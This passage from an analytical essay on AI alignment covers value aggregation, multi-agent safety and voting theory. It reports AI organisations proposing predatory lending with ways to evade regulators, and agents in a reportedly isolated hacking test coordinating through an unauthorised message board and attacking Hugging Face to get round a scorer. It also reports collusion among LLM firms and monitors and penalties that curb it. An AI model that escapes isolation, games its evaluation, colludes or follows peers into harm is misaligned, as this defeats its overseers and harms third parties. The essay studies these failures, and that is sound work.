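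So CEV needs people's extrapolated wishes to overlap enough to give the AI something to do, but it doesn't need people to agree now, or a moral truth that exists apart from what people would want. It also needs a procedure for extrapolating those wishes, and the result may depend on the procedure. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people form many preferences as they act, rather than consulting a fixed list. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They also often value an option more after choosing it. An AI that took Fred through the same arguments in two different orders might therefore arrive at two different sets of wishes, and somebody would have to decide which set counted.

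Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences, instead of merely satisfying existing ones. This influence also makes negotiation harder, since an AI system might change what the negotiators want while they are still talking. Yudkowsky later judged CEV much too ambitious for a first attempt at superintelligence, but it remains the clearest alternative to negotiation because it offers a way for a goal to be right even if nobody has yet agreed to it.

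### The astronomer and the tailor

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument against this alternative in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, though they don't speak for the company. They think much of alignment research depends on an unstated *Axiom of Rational Convergence*. According to this axiom, unbiased and uncoerced rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

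Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of rational convergence to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Geometers can replace that assumption, keep most of the rest, and get the geometry of a curved surface instead of a flat one. Leibo and colleagues suspect that AI safety could similarly do without rational convergence. Researchers would then treat many disagreements as lasting conflicts of interest and value rather than as errors that better reasoning will remove.

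People who think the goal of alignment has to be negotiated argue mainly that some disagreements seem to survive any amount of education, information and time to think. Christians believe each person has a soul, which Buddhists deny. Some societies consider it fair to share equally, others to give according to need, effort or rank. People have lived together despite such differences, mostly with the help of courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. For example, someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling and still think it wrong.

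Leibo and colleagues also doubt that researchers could recognise universal values if they found them. Every culture has some rules that are essential for cooperation and others that are arbitrary, and people who grew up with them can't easily tell which are which, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. A researcher who looked for human values would therefore tend to find the values of her own community. An AI system that enforced those values everywhere would coerce people in other communities.

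The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt, rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". Leibo and colleagues turn this into a contrast between two kinds of researcher, the astronomer and the tailor. The astronomer asks how to align AI with human values, tries to see through bias and disagreement to the real structure of those values, and is afraid of misreading it. The tailor asks how we can live together, and uses conventions and institutions to join the mismatched pieces of cloth that are already there. The tailor's fear is of making a seam so rigid that it tears.

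They suggest four principles for designing AI systems:

1. *Contextual grounding.* A system should know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a company's technical support. A system that can't tell the difference has to be bland everywhere.
2. *Community customization.* Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
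3. *Continual adaptation.* A system should keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release, as people do.
4. *Polycentric governance.* Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each make some of the decisions, so that no one body makes them all.

A company could still train one general model for everybody. It would keep the basic safety rules, and others would adapt copies to their own purposes. Leibo and colleagues admit that contextual grounding requires a lot of personal data, and want strong privacy protections.

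They are right that people can live in peace without agreeing on values. Their evidence against convergence is weaker, because the axiom is about ideal people with unlimited time and no biases, whom nobody has ever observed. They also extend the argument to facts, claiming that what a society accepts as a fact depends on norms that vary between cultures. The case for negotiation doesn't depend on this claim, and engineers will find it awkward, since a bridge with a cracked girder may fall whatever the local standards of evidence are.

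One reader of the version that Leibo and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong also objected that they had misunderstood CEV, which acts where human values cohere and does not impose "coherence out of nowhere". Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody always has to turn the idea into a working procedure, and that people from another culture couldn't distinguish the result from imposed values. That is a fair reply, but it applies to their own four principles too. Dividing power among many bodies and letting communities set their own norms are ideas that also come from particular traditions, and many governments reject them.

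Another reader considered some practices "moral atrocities full stop" and would not compromise with a community that regarded them as essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues accept some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but defend them as practical rules for keeping the peace rather than as timeless truths. Either way, someone has to decide how much a community may customise, and people's values will influence that decision.

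### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel has spent several years on the question of who should decide. The differences among his possible targets for alignment matter most when more than one person is involved. Suppose a tenant who is moving out tells a robot to load all the boxes into her van, and some of them belong to her flatmate. A robot aligned with her instructions takes everything. One aligned with her intentions leaves his boxes behind only if she had forgotten about them. If she means to steal them and would profit from it, a robot aligned with her preferences or her interests takes them too. Gabriel is therefore looking for fair principles that combine several targets.

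Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two common answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with several parties. For example, helping a tenant can harm a flatmate, and a requirement to be harmless doesn't specify how to weigh the two. They also think both answers have the wrong kind of justification, because neither answer addresses the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. Their alternative is to align AI with the principles that a fair process produces. It follows that a model could obey its principles perfectly and still be misaligned, if a company had imposed them on people who had no say.

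But people also disagree about what is fair. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's approach and applies the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and one has a claim twice as strong. A doctor could give the dose to that patient, toss a coin, or hold a lottery that gives that patient a two-thirds chance. Each method has defenders who consider it the fair one. Voting rules raise similar disputes, which mathematicians have studied closely. People also have to decide who takes part, and whether foreigners, children or future generations count.

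In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on a written constitution, all methods now in use, fail to justify or legitimise a model's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree morally.

The rejoinder that fairness only moves the disagreement is largely correct, but the disagreement may be smaller once moved. People who will never agree about abortion often accept the same elections and courts. Their reasons aren't always noble. Leibo and colleagues observe that people also obey out of self-interest, out of habit, or because the state will force them to. An AI company has no police and nobody elected it, so it may have more trouble than a court getting the losing side to accept its decisions.

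No process can consult everyone each time a robot comes across a vase. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues including Gabriel, proposes that AI systems estimate what the affected people would agree to, using rules of thumb that need little computation when those are good enough. This is practical, but it moves the proposal back towards CEV, since an AI's estimate of an agreement replaces the agreement. People would still need a way to tell the system when its estimate is wrong.

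### Three ways for a system to be misaligned

Even if people agreed on principles, that would not be enough. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix uses the economic theory of principals, who delegate a task, and agents, who carry it out. He argues that an AI system can be misaligned along three axes: objectives (whether its formal goal matches the real one), information (whether people can observe and check what it does), and principals (whose goals it serves).

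His main example is software that predicts where police should patrol. The purpose is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than where crimes happen. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software sends more police there, who make more arrests. Residents are poorly placed to find or correct this fault in the objective because they know little about how the system works. Even if the software served the police department perfectly, it might still serve the residents badly.

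An improvement on one axis doesn't guarantee an improvement on another, and may make the other worse. If developers consult more groups, for example, the objective becomes harder to write. LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a more diverse public. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had one well-defined task and few people with a direct stake in it.

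Agreement gets harder as more people are involved. If each person has an independent 95% chance of accepting a rule, the chance that everyone accepts it is about 36% for 20 people and only about 0.6% for 100. Real opinions aren't independent, and few institutions require unanimity, so a common target is still possible, but most targets will have opponents. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. His framework supports a weaker claim, since engineers already do much of the work on objectives and information. Better interpretability tools would also help the residents, if they were allowed to use them.

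### What people choose when researchers ask them

How far people disagree about AI is partly an empirical question. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fair rules for a society if they don't know what position they will have in it. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules that produced the greatest overall benefit.

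The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, which most participants believed to be people. Some positions in the group were much better than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who were already doing well. Some participants chose the assistant's rule before they knew their own position, and the rest chose afterwards.

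In the second study, with 890 people, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high among those who didn't know their position. If half of the informed group had chosen this rule, about 72% of the other group would have done so. Three other studies also found a significant effect. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant effect, so the wording may have caused part of the effect in the others.

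The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they still endorsed their rule. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Choices to collect the most trees were less stable. Only 29% of participants who had made them without knowing their position kept them when they stood to lose.

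People's political views predicted little about their choices, while mentions of fairness in their explanations predicted a good deal. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a procedure can make people less selfish and their choices more stable. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because participants could choose between only two rules, both written by the researchers.

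Two American projects asked about AI more directly. In 2024 Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The participants then judged which values were wiser in each situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

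The year before, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. The resulting constitution shared about half its content with the one Anthropic had written, and a model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and less biased on a standard test. But the organisers kept only the statements with broad support across groups of voters with different opinions, so they dropped the ones people would have had to negotiate.

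OpenAI's call for proposals on democratic input to AI had similar results. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, most participating teams aimed for general statements or principles, which don't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Americans, at least, seem able to agree on many general rules for AI and to accept some procedures whose results they wouldn't have chosen. None of these projects tested whether Americans would accept a specific ruling that made them give up something they cared about, or whether Americans and Chinese people would endorse the same constitution.

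### If nobody can steer the system

Yudkowsky's rocket engineers would object that people are arguing about where to land on the Moon when they can't yet leave the Earth. If developers can't make a system pursue the target they choose, it hardly matters which target people agree on. One forum reader made a similar objection to Leibo and colleagues. The reader expected fully autonomous AI, faster and smarter than people, before 2028, and thought that "pleasant talk of how to make chatbots polite" missed the point.

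Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness is only the form inappropriate behaviour takes today. They expect the same kind of failure to do far more damage as people give AI systems more authority, and they believe that what developers learn from governing chatbots will carry over. This assumes that weak systems are a good guide to strong ones, which theorists doubt. They also considered AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback people give it. They call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when something tries to manipulate it, and for institutions that stop any one party from gaining overwhelming power. They don't explain how to build such feedback, and the institutions would work only while the other parties were still strong enough to enforce them.

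A reader who liked the essay inadvertently raised a harder problem. Hunters can watch animals follow norms without adopting those norms themselves, because human biology disposes us to learn norms from other humans, not from deer. An AI system might likewise study our norms without caring about them. If so, people would first have to find out how to make it care, and they can't do that by bargaining with one another.

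The objection therefore shows that negotiation isn't sufficient. The choice of target still matters, because developers can already steer their models well enough for their choices to affect what millions of people read. Better control would make the choice more important, since whoever held the controls could get what they wanted. Even an AI designed only to accept correction needs somebody to correct it. If its developer and its government gave it opposite corrections, a theory of corrigibility alone would not determine which it should obey.

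### How much agreement survival needs

Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so preventing extinction shouldn't require Christians and Buddhists to agree about the soul. One forum reader thought an AI would need only "the bare minimum of human values", such as not killing people. Yudkowsky has similarly said since 2022 that nearly all of the difficulty is in building a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone, and that disputes about finer values can wait.

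Leibo and colleagues reply that "prevent human extinction" is a slogan until someone turns it into a plan, and that any plan forces people to choose between values. People have to decide what to give up now, which parts of human life are essential to preserve, and who will bear the burden. Without enough agreement at the outset, each party may wait for the others and the plan may never begin. Leibo and colleagues call this the *start-up problem*. They add that even after the plan begins, some parties may leave the burden to others, and that many cultures rank certain sacred values above survival.

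This is a good argument about policy but a weaker one about what to build into an AI system. A ten-year halt to AI development might delay a cure for somebody who has five years to live. That person and a healthy parent of small children could both want humanity to survive and still vote differently on the halt. But neither would object to an AI system that refused to exterminate people. The rule against killing has disputed cases, such as turning off life support, and a hospital would have to settle those before using the system. But people don't need to settle them to know that killing everyone is forbidden.

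Another forum reader suggested a way to combine negotiation with something like CEV. Developers would first look for principles acceptable enough that rival groups felt less need to race one another. They would then prefer whichever allowed outcome people would be happiest with in hindsight. Leibo and colleagues objected that people can't coordinate around something they will know only afterwards, and that some groups would reject any estimate of it. The reader answered that hindsight was meant only to decide between paths on which people cooperated about equally well, and that estimating it looked feasible. Not everyone would have to accept the estimate, because the groups would already have accepted the principles that limited it.

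## The case that safety depends on groups and institutions

Even a model that follows principles people have agreed on may help a swindler who lies about his plans, or take part in something harmful when many copies of it work together. Some researchers therefore think that safety is a property of the whole system of models, users, surrounding software and the rules they all work under. If so, nobody can establish safety by examining a model alone.

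Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples was phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A message asking a customer to log in and check an invoice is legitimate if the link leads to the company's website and fraudulent if it leads to a copy. A model that only writes the message can't distinguish the two. An email provider can check the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Their argument is weaker for an AI agent that also builds the fake website and collects the passwords, because it has enough information to recognise the fraud.

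Großmann argues more broadly that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group, even when no criminal is involved. One of his examples is a public office that invites comments from citizens. Sending hundreds of comments was always possible, but it took time, and the office relied on that. Suppose its staff can read 500 comments a month and AI assistants help residents send 50,000. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, but the office can't work. Better training for the assistants would not help much, because the office needs a new procedure.

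Großmann also does not think that researchers can avoid the problem by aligning groups instead of single systems. A well-behaved group still has to deal with other groups, people and institutions, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

### Loyal systems in a bad race

In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the safety researcher Andrew Critch describes companies handing more and more of their management to AI. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, grow faster than those that keep people in charge, and gradually use up resources that humans need to live. No single system plans this. If one company slowed down, a competitor would take its place, so replacing any particular AI system would change little.

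Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that the story still depended on misaligned systems. He argued that a company's owners do not want to die, so an AI system that really served them would warn them where things were heading and help them respond.

A warning may not be enough, though. Suppose ten companies can each earn 10 by adopting a process, but each adopter's pollution costs all ten companies 2 each. A company gains 8 by adopting the process, whatever the others do. If all ten adopt it, each earns 10 but loses 20. This is a *collective action problem*, in which all would gain from cooperating but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. An AI system perfectly loyal to one company would explain this to the company's owners and might still advise them to adopt the process, unless the ten companies could make a binding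 agreement.

Christiano's best answer is that loyal AI systems would also make such agreements easier to negotiate. That is plausible, and it would make the disaster Critch describes less likely, but someone would still have to enforce the agreements. Christiano and Critch disagree partly about how much danger would remain once each system served its owner well. Experiments on groups of AI agents are useful because stories can't settle that question.

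### One agent or a whole firm

The main experiment comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", in which several agents built from the same model took different roles, communicated and worked towards a common goal. Most of the results are for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to follow its published constitution.

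Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, where AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a business proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so each harmful solution was one that had tempted real companies. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

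The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. One task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, although false stories tended to attract more. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

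Every solution received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. In the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and measured views, costs, misinformation and missed cases of sepsis. In the consultancy, an AI judge graded the proposals. The business rubric came from consulting competitions, and the ethics rubric was adapted from Claude's constitution, so "ethics" here means following the developer's own principles.

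The loan task shows the difference most clearly. A regional bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. Shen and colleagues report that a single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, called this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It added a compliance plan to minimise regulators' attention. The single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisations scored 0.8 and 0.35.

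Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the organisations' average score minus the single agents' score.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
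| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, both improved by 0.213, so the gap did not change. Wherever the ethics gap closed, the organisations' business advantage also shrank. Much of the Opus 4.1 consultancy's effectiveness may have come from proposing things a single agent would not.

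### How the ethics got lost

Refusals accounted for about 22% of single agents' lead in ethics scores. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher with refusals included and 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal.

The AI judge probably exaggerated the difference. It gave the single agents an average of 0.85 and the organisations 0.42. Human raters, who saw 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them, gave averages of 0.72 and 0.38. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, but they also scored the single agents higher, by a margin about four-fifths as large as the judge's.

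Transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow jobs, and agents tended to ignore whatever was not in their job descriptions. An agent that calculated financial projections did not consider whether the loans were fair, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, in the news task, the teams almost always built an AI predictor with no explicit safeguards, while single agents mostly combined a predictor with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters.

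Agents that objected had little effect. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. One of the coders devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy anyway. Psychologists call the human version of this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everybody assumes somebody else is checking. Adding reviewers in a simple way did not close the gap.

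Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but the result does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini followed the email format so poorly that its organisations did worse at business than single agents. The organisation's hierarchy mattered surprisingly little. Across 90 sampled consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, it mattered less than the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics.

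Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary teams go wrong. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's principles when it works alone but not when it works in an organisation, and the evidence supports this. But the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 shows how quickly such a finding can go out of date.

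### What a thousand agents agree to call something

Shen and colleagues compared one agent with a group, while Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used a naming game in which two agents, drawn at random from a population, each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. The whole population nearly always ends up agreeing on one word, although nobody asks the agents to agree.

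Groups often chose differently from how single agents did. Agents built from GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African" before interacting, but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from about 60% for groups of three to 72% for ten, 98% for a hundred and 100% for a thousand. Agents built from Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

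Some of this is ordinary statistics, because voting can amplify a small preference. If each member of a committee has a 60% chance of voting for a proposal, a majority will back it about 75% of the time in a committee of 11 and 98% of the time in one of 101. But if the members have no preference, either outcome is equally likely however many vote, so voting can't explain the GPT-4o result.

Agents' memory of what they have heard can bias a group. Suppose an agent that has just heard "African" repeats it 90% of the time, while one that has just heard "White" repeats it only 70% of the time. A test of new agents would find no bias, because the bias appears only in how they respond to others, but after enough meetings it determines the outcome.

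Flint and colleagues turned this idea into a theory. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible state of an agent's memory, of which there are 1,365. For very large populations, they then calculated how the share of agents in each state changes:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sum represents those arriving. When the two balance, the population has settled. The equation explains why large populations that reach agreement always choose the same word. It also explains why large Llama populations could fail to settle between "less" and "more", because agreement on either word was unstable.

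The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents could therefore miss what ten thousand will do. However, misalignment in this experiment means only a difference between what agents prefer alone and what they choose together, which need not be bad for anyone. All the agents also came from the same model and could meet any other agent, which is rarely true of agents in real use.

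### Twelve hundred agents that should have been alone

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking skills in which agents were meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

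The incident began with agents that had been given impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. These agents looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the codes that would prove success, but they believed the scoring program would also read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

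As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the hundreds of agents that helped attack a company were trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist. More communication among the agents had spread their mistake without correcting it.

The agents were quite well organised. One took on the job of coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid spoiling one another's work. Some ran experiments to help the rest, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. METR thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

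The records also contain the agents' written reasoning. Agents joined an attack they considered unethical because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Großmann quotes one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Of 533 agents already on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. At least one judged the plan malicious and stayed out, but this did not stop the others.

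This evidence has unusual weaknesses. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than people could read, so they relied heavily on agents built from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR warns that its AI analysts made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have made the attack look better coordinated than it was. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acts. But the number of messages and participants does not depend on how anyone interprets the agents' motives.

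### Whether better training would have prevented it

If every agent had stopped when it recognised that the attack was out of bounds, there would have been no attack. The agents had the relevant knowledge, so in one sense the incident looks like a failure of individual alignment that happened 700 times.

Preventing every proposal to attack would require each agent to be very reliable. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of proposing an attack, at least one would almost certainly do so. To keep the chance of even one proposal below 1%, developers would have to reduce each agent's chance to about 1 in 120,000. It would probably be easier to train agents not to join an attack that another agent proposes. A lone attacker would still be a problem, but a smaller one than an attacker with hundreds of helpers.

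Training may also have contributed to the attack. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour. A company usually wants its agents to accept work from one another, but it wants them to refuse work from a stranger on an unauthorised message board. They can reliably refuse such work only if a rule establishes who may give orders and a record shows who is giving them.

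OpenAI could have stopped the attack without changing the models, by isolating the agents properly or removing the impossible tasks. It might also have watched for messages between agents that were not supposed to be able to send any. The agents used the board for more than two days before the attack began, and OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Either better-behaved models or better arrangements might have been enough in this case, but people could have tested the arrangements without knowing what any model was inclined to do.

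### Rules, monitors and fines

Several researchers want to design such arrangements. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues propose treating safety as a problem of incentives. A *governance graph*, published in advance, would set out who may act, what others can observe, the penalty for each violation and how evidence is recorded. Monitors would apply its rules while the agents worked. Pierucci and colleagues hope that agents would then do best by following the rules, whatever their hidden goals.

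In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two companies run by language models repeatedly decided how much of several products to sell. Earlier researchers had found that such agents learn to divide the market between them without being told to.

Suppose two companies can each sell two products that cost nothing to produce, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If both companies sell both products and compete, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If they instead divide the market, with each selling only one product, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, and buyers pay 50% more per unit. Colluding is unprofitable on average only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the extra profit of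 4. If a monitor detects collusion half the time, the fine must be above 8.

The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models. In the first, the agents faced only the market. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion. In the third, one program checked the public results for signs of collusion, and another imposed the penalties listed in the governance graph and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly.

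Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs with no rules (45 runs) and 5.6% of the runs with monitoring and penalties (5 runs). The average severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban produced no reliable improvement.

This is evidence that enforcement can change how AI agents behave when the models stay the same, but it is limited to markets with two companies and a form of collusion that the designers knew how to detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed that penalties work better than instructions, but the written ban was only a prompt, so it remains unclear whether penalties work better than training.

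Penalties also deter agents less when they have little to lose. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents acted as recruiters, seeking out others with little of their budget left and persuading some of them to risk their own tasks. The agents they sought out were close to the end of their runs and had less to lose, so a fine would have deterred them less too.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes holding human or organisational operators responsible, since people can copy or replace an agent but can't so easily replace the company behind it. His seven principles draw largely on research into how human communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct one another. Participants should contribute to what they use. Those who judge the work should not be those who produce it, and they should reach their views independently, because agents built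 from the same model may all make the same mistake. People should set the goals and revise rules that fail.

Törnberg also wants agents' decisions to be open to appeal. In his main example, a scientific journal run by AI agents, the editors would record the reasons for their decisions, and an independent body could overturn those decisions. He warns that appeals will repeat the original bias if the people or agents who hear them are not really independent. He has built such a journal, MoltJournal, but reports no results from it. The case for appeals therefore still rests on experience with human institutions, whereas monitoring and sanctions were tested in the market experiment.

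The Hugging Face agents are also a warning, because their roles, conventions and division of labour helped them do harm. As Törnberg acknowledges, rules can make a group more capable without making its purposes better.

### Groups, or poorly trained individuals

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still blame the individual models. On this view, an agent that stops emailing a colleague who objects to predatory lending, or that helps to attack a company because its peers are doing so, was never well aligned. Großmann lends this view some support by conceding that such agents may not have been perfectly aligned to begin with. The gap also nearly closed in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings when Anthropic improved the model, although nobody had redesigned the organisations.

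The news task counts against the sceptic, because the better model did not change the gap. So does the overwhelmed public office, where it is hard to name an assistant that did anything wrong. But the sceptic's explanation is at least as good as Großmann's for the cases that look most like misconduct.

A theorist can add that institutions do not replace theory, since anyone who designs them needs to know how groups of agents behave. Work by Flint and colleagues strongly supports this. They predicted what large populations would do from the measured responses of single agents, so the group had no unexplained property of its own. Tests of isolated agents had missed the bias because they covered only one of 1,365 memory states, the empty one. In that sense alignment might compose after all, if researchers measured how each agent responds to others and had the right equation. But an agent at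 work can receive any email or file, so nobody could list all its states, and a theory would have to rely on far fewer measurements.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would define in advance what counts as a violation. They would test agents individually, giving each the same narrow job, messages and pressure from colleagues that it would meet in a group, and use the results to predict how often groups would fail. Then, as Törnberg suggests, they would run matched populations on the same tasks with the same tools. Some agents would have ordinary training, and others would have extra training against following their peers into violations. Half of each kind would work under monitoring and sanctions.

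If the extra training alone reduced the groups' failures to the level of single agents, even on new tasks and in larger groups, the sceptic would be right. If agents that had passed every individual test still failed together, and only the monitoring and sanctions reduced those failures, safety would depend on institutions as Großmann claims. Accurate predictions for groups of new sizes would support the theorist, whichever remedy worked.

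Writing down the violations in advance would be the hardest part. An agent that calculates an interest rate for a colleague may not know that the colleague plans to offer the loan only in poor districts. Researchers could reasonably require the agent to ask, or reasonably decide that asking is the manager's job. But if they choose after reading the finished proposal, they can blame any group failure on one member, so no result could count against the sceptic.

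## What mathematics says about reaching agreement

People who compare alignment to diplomacy can still look for mathematical laws. Mathematicians have studied voting since the eighteenth century, and economists have had an exact theory of bargaining since 1950. Many of the best-known theorems in these fields are about what voters and bargainers cannot have, and all of them depend on assumptions that real negotiators may not meet.

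### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick wild mushrooms for dinner. It could refuse (A), help with a warning (B) or help freely (C). Three equally large groups of voters rank these options differently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A | B | C |
| Moderate | B | C | A |
| Blunt | C | A | B |

The blunt voters most want a straight answer (C) and prefer a refusal (A) to a lecture (B). A beats B by two to one, because the cautious and blunt groups prefer it. B beats C by the same margin, because the cautious and moderate groups prefer it. But C also beats A by two to one, because the moderate and blunt groups prefer it. So whichever option the chatbot chooses, two thirds of the voters prefer a specific alternative.

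If most members of a committee prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. Voting on A against B first, and then on the winner against C, leads to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

Each voter here ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. An AI system that tried to do what most people prefer would fail however much it knew about them, because a majority would prefer some other option to whichever one it chose. Coherent extrapolated volition would not solve this if the majority's preferences still formed a cycle after extrapolation.

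### Arrow's theorem and ways around it

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose two or more voters each rank at least three options, and a rule has to combine their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
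- *Consistency.* If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- *Unanimity.* If everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
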